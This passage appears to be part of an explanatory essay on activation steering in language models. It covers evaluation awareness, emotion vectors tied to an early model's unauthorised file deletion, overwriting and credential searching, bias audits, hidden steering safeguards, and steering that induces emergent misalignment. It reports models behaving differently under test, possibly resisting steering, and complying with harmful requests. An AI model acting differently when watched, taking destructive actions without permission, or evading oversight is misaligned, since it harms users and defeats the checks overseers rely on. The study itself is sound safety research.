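The effect of evaluation awareness also varies between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering against it doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks but had mixed effects on other models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering towards it made four open models more likely to say that they were in a test, by varying amounts. At some combinations of layer and strength, Qwen3 32B returned empty responses, which a safety test that counted only harmful responses would score as safe.

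*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026) describes a vector with mixed content. The vector was built from 270 contrast pairs and pointed from a human evaluator towards an automated grader. Adding it made a model behave worse in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly better in one about blackmail.

A reader replying to the post split the vector into one part for who does the evaluating and another for the criterion. On a measure of power-seeking, the model scored 19 without steering and 33 with the whole vector. The evaluator part alone raised the score to 42, while the criterion part alone lowered it to 13. A random vector gave 24. Because the two parts pushed the score in opposite directions, the effect of the whole vector is a poor guide to the effect of either part.

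Changing the test may reduce evaluation awareness more reliably than steering does. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that awareness in open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. A prompt change is also easier to interpret than a vector because anyone can read it.

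More capable models may also notice steering. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) compares a steering vector to a drug whose effects a person can recognise and resist. If a model could recognise and resist steering, its good behaviour under steering would be weaker evidence that it behaves well when it isn't being steered.

### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

Several rough vectors can be better than one precise vector for investigating what causes a behaviour. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions that users hadn't authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. Anthropic cut off real coding transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue from there many times, with different vectors added.

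The vectors included ones for emotions and personality traits, as well as sparse-autoencoder features. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for being perfectionist, cautious or analytical.

The direction of these effects surprised Anthropic. It suggests that negative emotions make the model stop and think, much as they lead people to ruminate. In transcripts without steering, positive emotion vectors were likewise more active just before destructive actions than in similar transcripts where the model paused to think, while the negative and careful vectors were less active.

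Noise does little to weaken this evidence. Each vector is imprecise, but vectors built for different words give results that are consistent with each other and with the model's unsteered behavior. Chance errors would have to line up across all the vectors to produce that pattern.

The agreement doesn't establish that emotions are the cause, because the vectors may share a confound. Texts about frustration usually describe something going wrong, so adding the frustration vector might make the model register a problem rather than put it in a frustrated state. This distinction matters a great deal for claims that the model has something like emotions, but it may not matter much for preventing destructive actions, since both explanations suggest getting the model to deliberate.

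The same investigation shows that testing a vector at only one strength can be misleading. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Steering against a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced this searching, because the model used ordinary means instead. Steering towards the feature also reduced it, because the model identified the search as dangerous and refused. In other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature increased misbehaviour, and stronger steering led to refusals.

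### Auditing for bias

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses vectors to test whether a model's decisions depend on gender or race. The usual test changes a word in the input, for example from "male" to "female", and compares the outputs. But even if changing that word has no effect, the model's output may still depend on a name or a way of speaking.

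Their vectors are weighted averages of activations, taken after subtracting the mean activation for neutral prompts. Examples count for more when the model's predictions lean strongly towards one group. To audit a decision, they remove explicit mentions of gender from the input, move the activation to a neutral position along the vector, and steer at strengths from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The slope of the decision against steering strength measures the model's sensitivity to gender.

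In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a loan applicant is a bad credit risk. The table gives the difference between women and men in percentage points, and a negative number means the model rates women as less risky.

| Model | Vector from gendered language | Vector from texts about identity | Gender stated in the profile | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
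| Ministral 8B | −2.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 8B | −3.7 | −2.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

Steering with either vector revealed bias in Llama 3.1, while stating the applicant's gender revealed almost none. Names given almost only to girls or only to boys produced a similar difference, which is good evidence that the bias revealed by the vectors is real. The columns aren't on exactly the same scale, because the slopes measure the change per unit of steering and the range from −1 to 1 covers two units.

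The results for race are harder to interpret. In another task, the models decided whether to convict a defendant based on a short text in African American or mainstream white English. Steering towards the black end of the race vector raised conviction rates by 2 to 20 points across all four models and both vectors tested, but stating that the defendant was black lowered them by 6 to 15 points.

Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that their two vectors agree with each other better than the two prompt-based tests do, but two vectors can agree because they share a confound. The models may also treat race differently when a prompt states it than when a text only implies it, in which case both results could be right.

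A sensitivity score includes the effect of everything in the vector. If g is the gradient of the decision with respect to the activation, and v is the sum of a gender part f and an error e, the score is

g · v = g · f + g · e

If the error e is 0.3 times as long as f but the decision is ten times as sensitive to it, the error contributes three times as much to the score as gender does. Cyberey and colleagues checked for one form of this problem. Steering changed the influence of the main credit variables, such as credit history, by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07. This suggests that steering had little effect on how those variables were used, but it doesn't rule out an error along a direction that none of them represents.

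The method works well for finding possible bias, which an auditor can then confirm with names or other realistic inputs. Deciding whether a model passes a legal limit requires more precision. With a limit of 2 points, Ministral would fail with one gender vector and pass with the other. For Saul 7B, a language model for law, the two race vectors increased conviction by 19.7 and 4.6 points. The increases differed partly because the vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

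### Steering as a safeguard

Researchers have proposed steering models while they run to make them less sycophantic, more truthful or more likely to refuse harmful requests. A vector that works on average can be useful when a single failure does little harm, as with a slightly flattering answer. The exceptions matter more when a single failure is serious. In Braun's tests, adding a vector made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions.

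Anyone trying to misuse a model can also try more than once. In the best result of D'Incà and colleagues, a steered model refused 78.5% of unsafe images. If the attempts were independent, someone with three such images would have a 52% chance of getting at least one through. The same vector seems more useful when added to another safeguard. If a separate filter missed 2% of unsafe images and steering stopped 78.5% of those, about 0.4% would get through, provided that the two didn't tend to fail on the same images.

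There is little public evidence that any widely used assistant relies on steering for honesty or refusals. The clearest case of a developer announcing steering for a deployed model came in June 2026, when Anthropic wanted to limit how much Claude Fable 5 could help develop frontier AI models. The first version of the system card listed steering vectors as a possible method, along with prompt changes and light fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and users wouldn't have been able to see them.

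Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after a backlash, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Requests that trigger the safeguards now go visibly to an older model. Anthropic's changelog for *Claude Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the safeguards changed, but it is unclear whether steering vectors were ever active.

Making a model less helpful doesn't require a precise direction, because steering strongly in many different directions will do it. The system that decides which requests to steer has to be accurate, because if it steers the wrong request and the steering is hidden, the user gets a worse answer and has no way of knowing.

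### Steering that makes a model less safe

A vector can also cause harmful behavior well outside the area it came from. Earlier work found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, built on this finding by averaging the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on the same prompts. When they added this vector to the original Qwen3.5 27B, it gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, although it had given almost none before.

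Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers. The effect appeared in several families of open models, but its size depended heavily on the model and the layer. At high steering strengths, harmful answers grew less common as the text became incoherent.

Cao and colleagues describe steering as generally more severe than fine-tuning because it produced more harmful answers overall, with less irrelevant code in them. But it was clearly more severe in only eight of the 16 categories. They also tripled the difference, so they compared an exaggerated version of the change with the original. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the results show that the model became more willing to comply, but don't show that it developed harmful aims of its own.

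Sampling error probably doesn't explain the breadth of the effect, since the average covered about 6,000 prompts. A precise estimate of how fine-tuning on insecure code changes a model includes all the side effects of that fine-tuning. Other researchers have found that steering open models with a vector can weaken their refusals, even when the vector has a harmless purpose such as enforcing an output format. Anyone who adds a vector to a model should therefore repeat the safety tests with the vector in place, however narrow its purpose seems.
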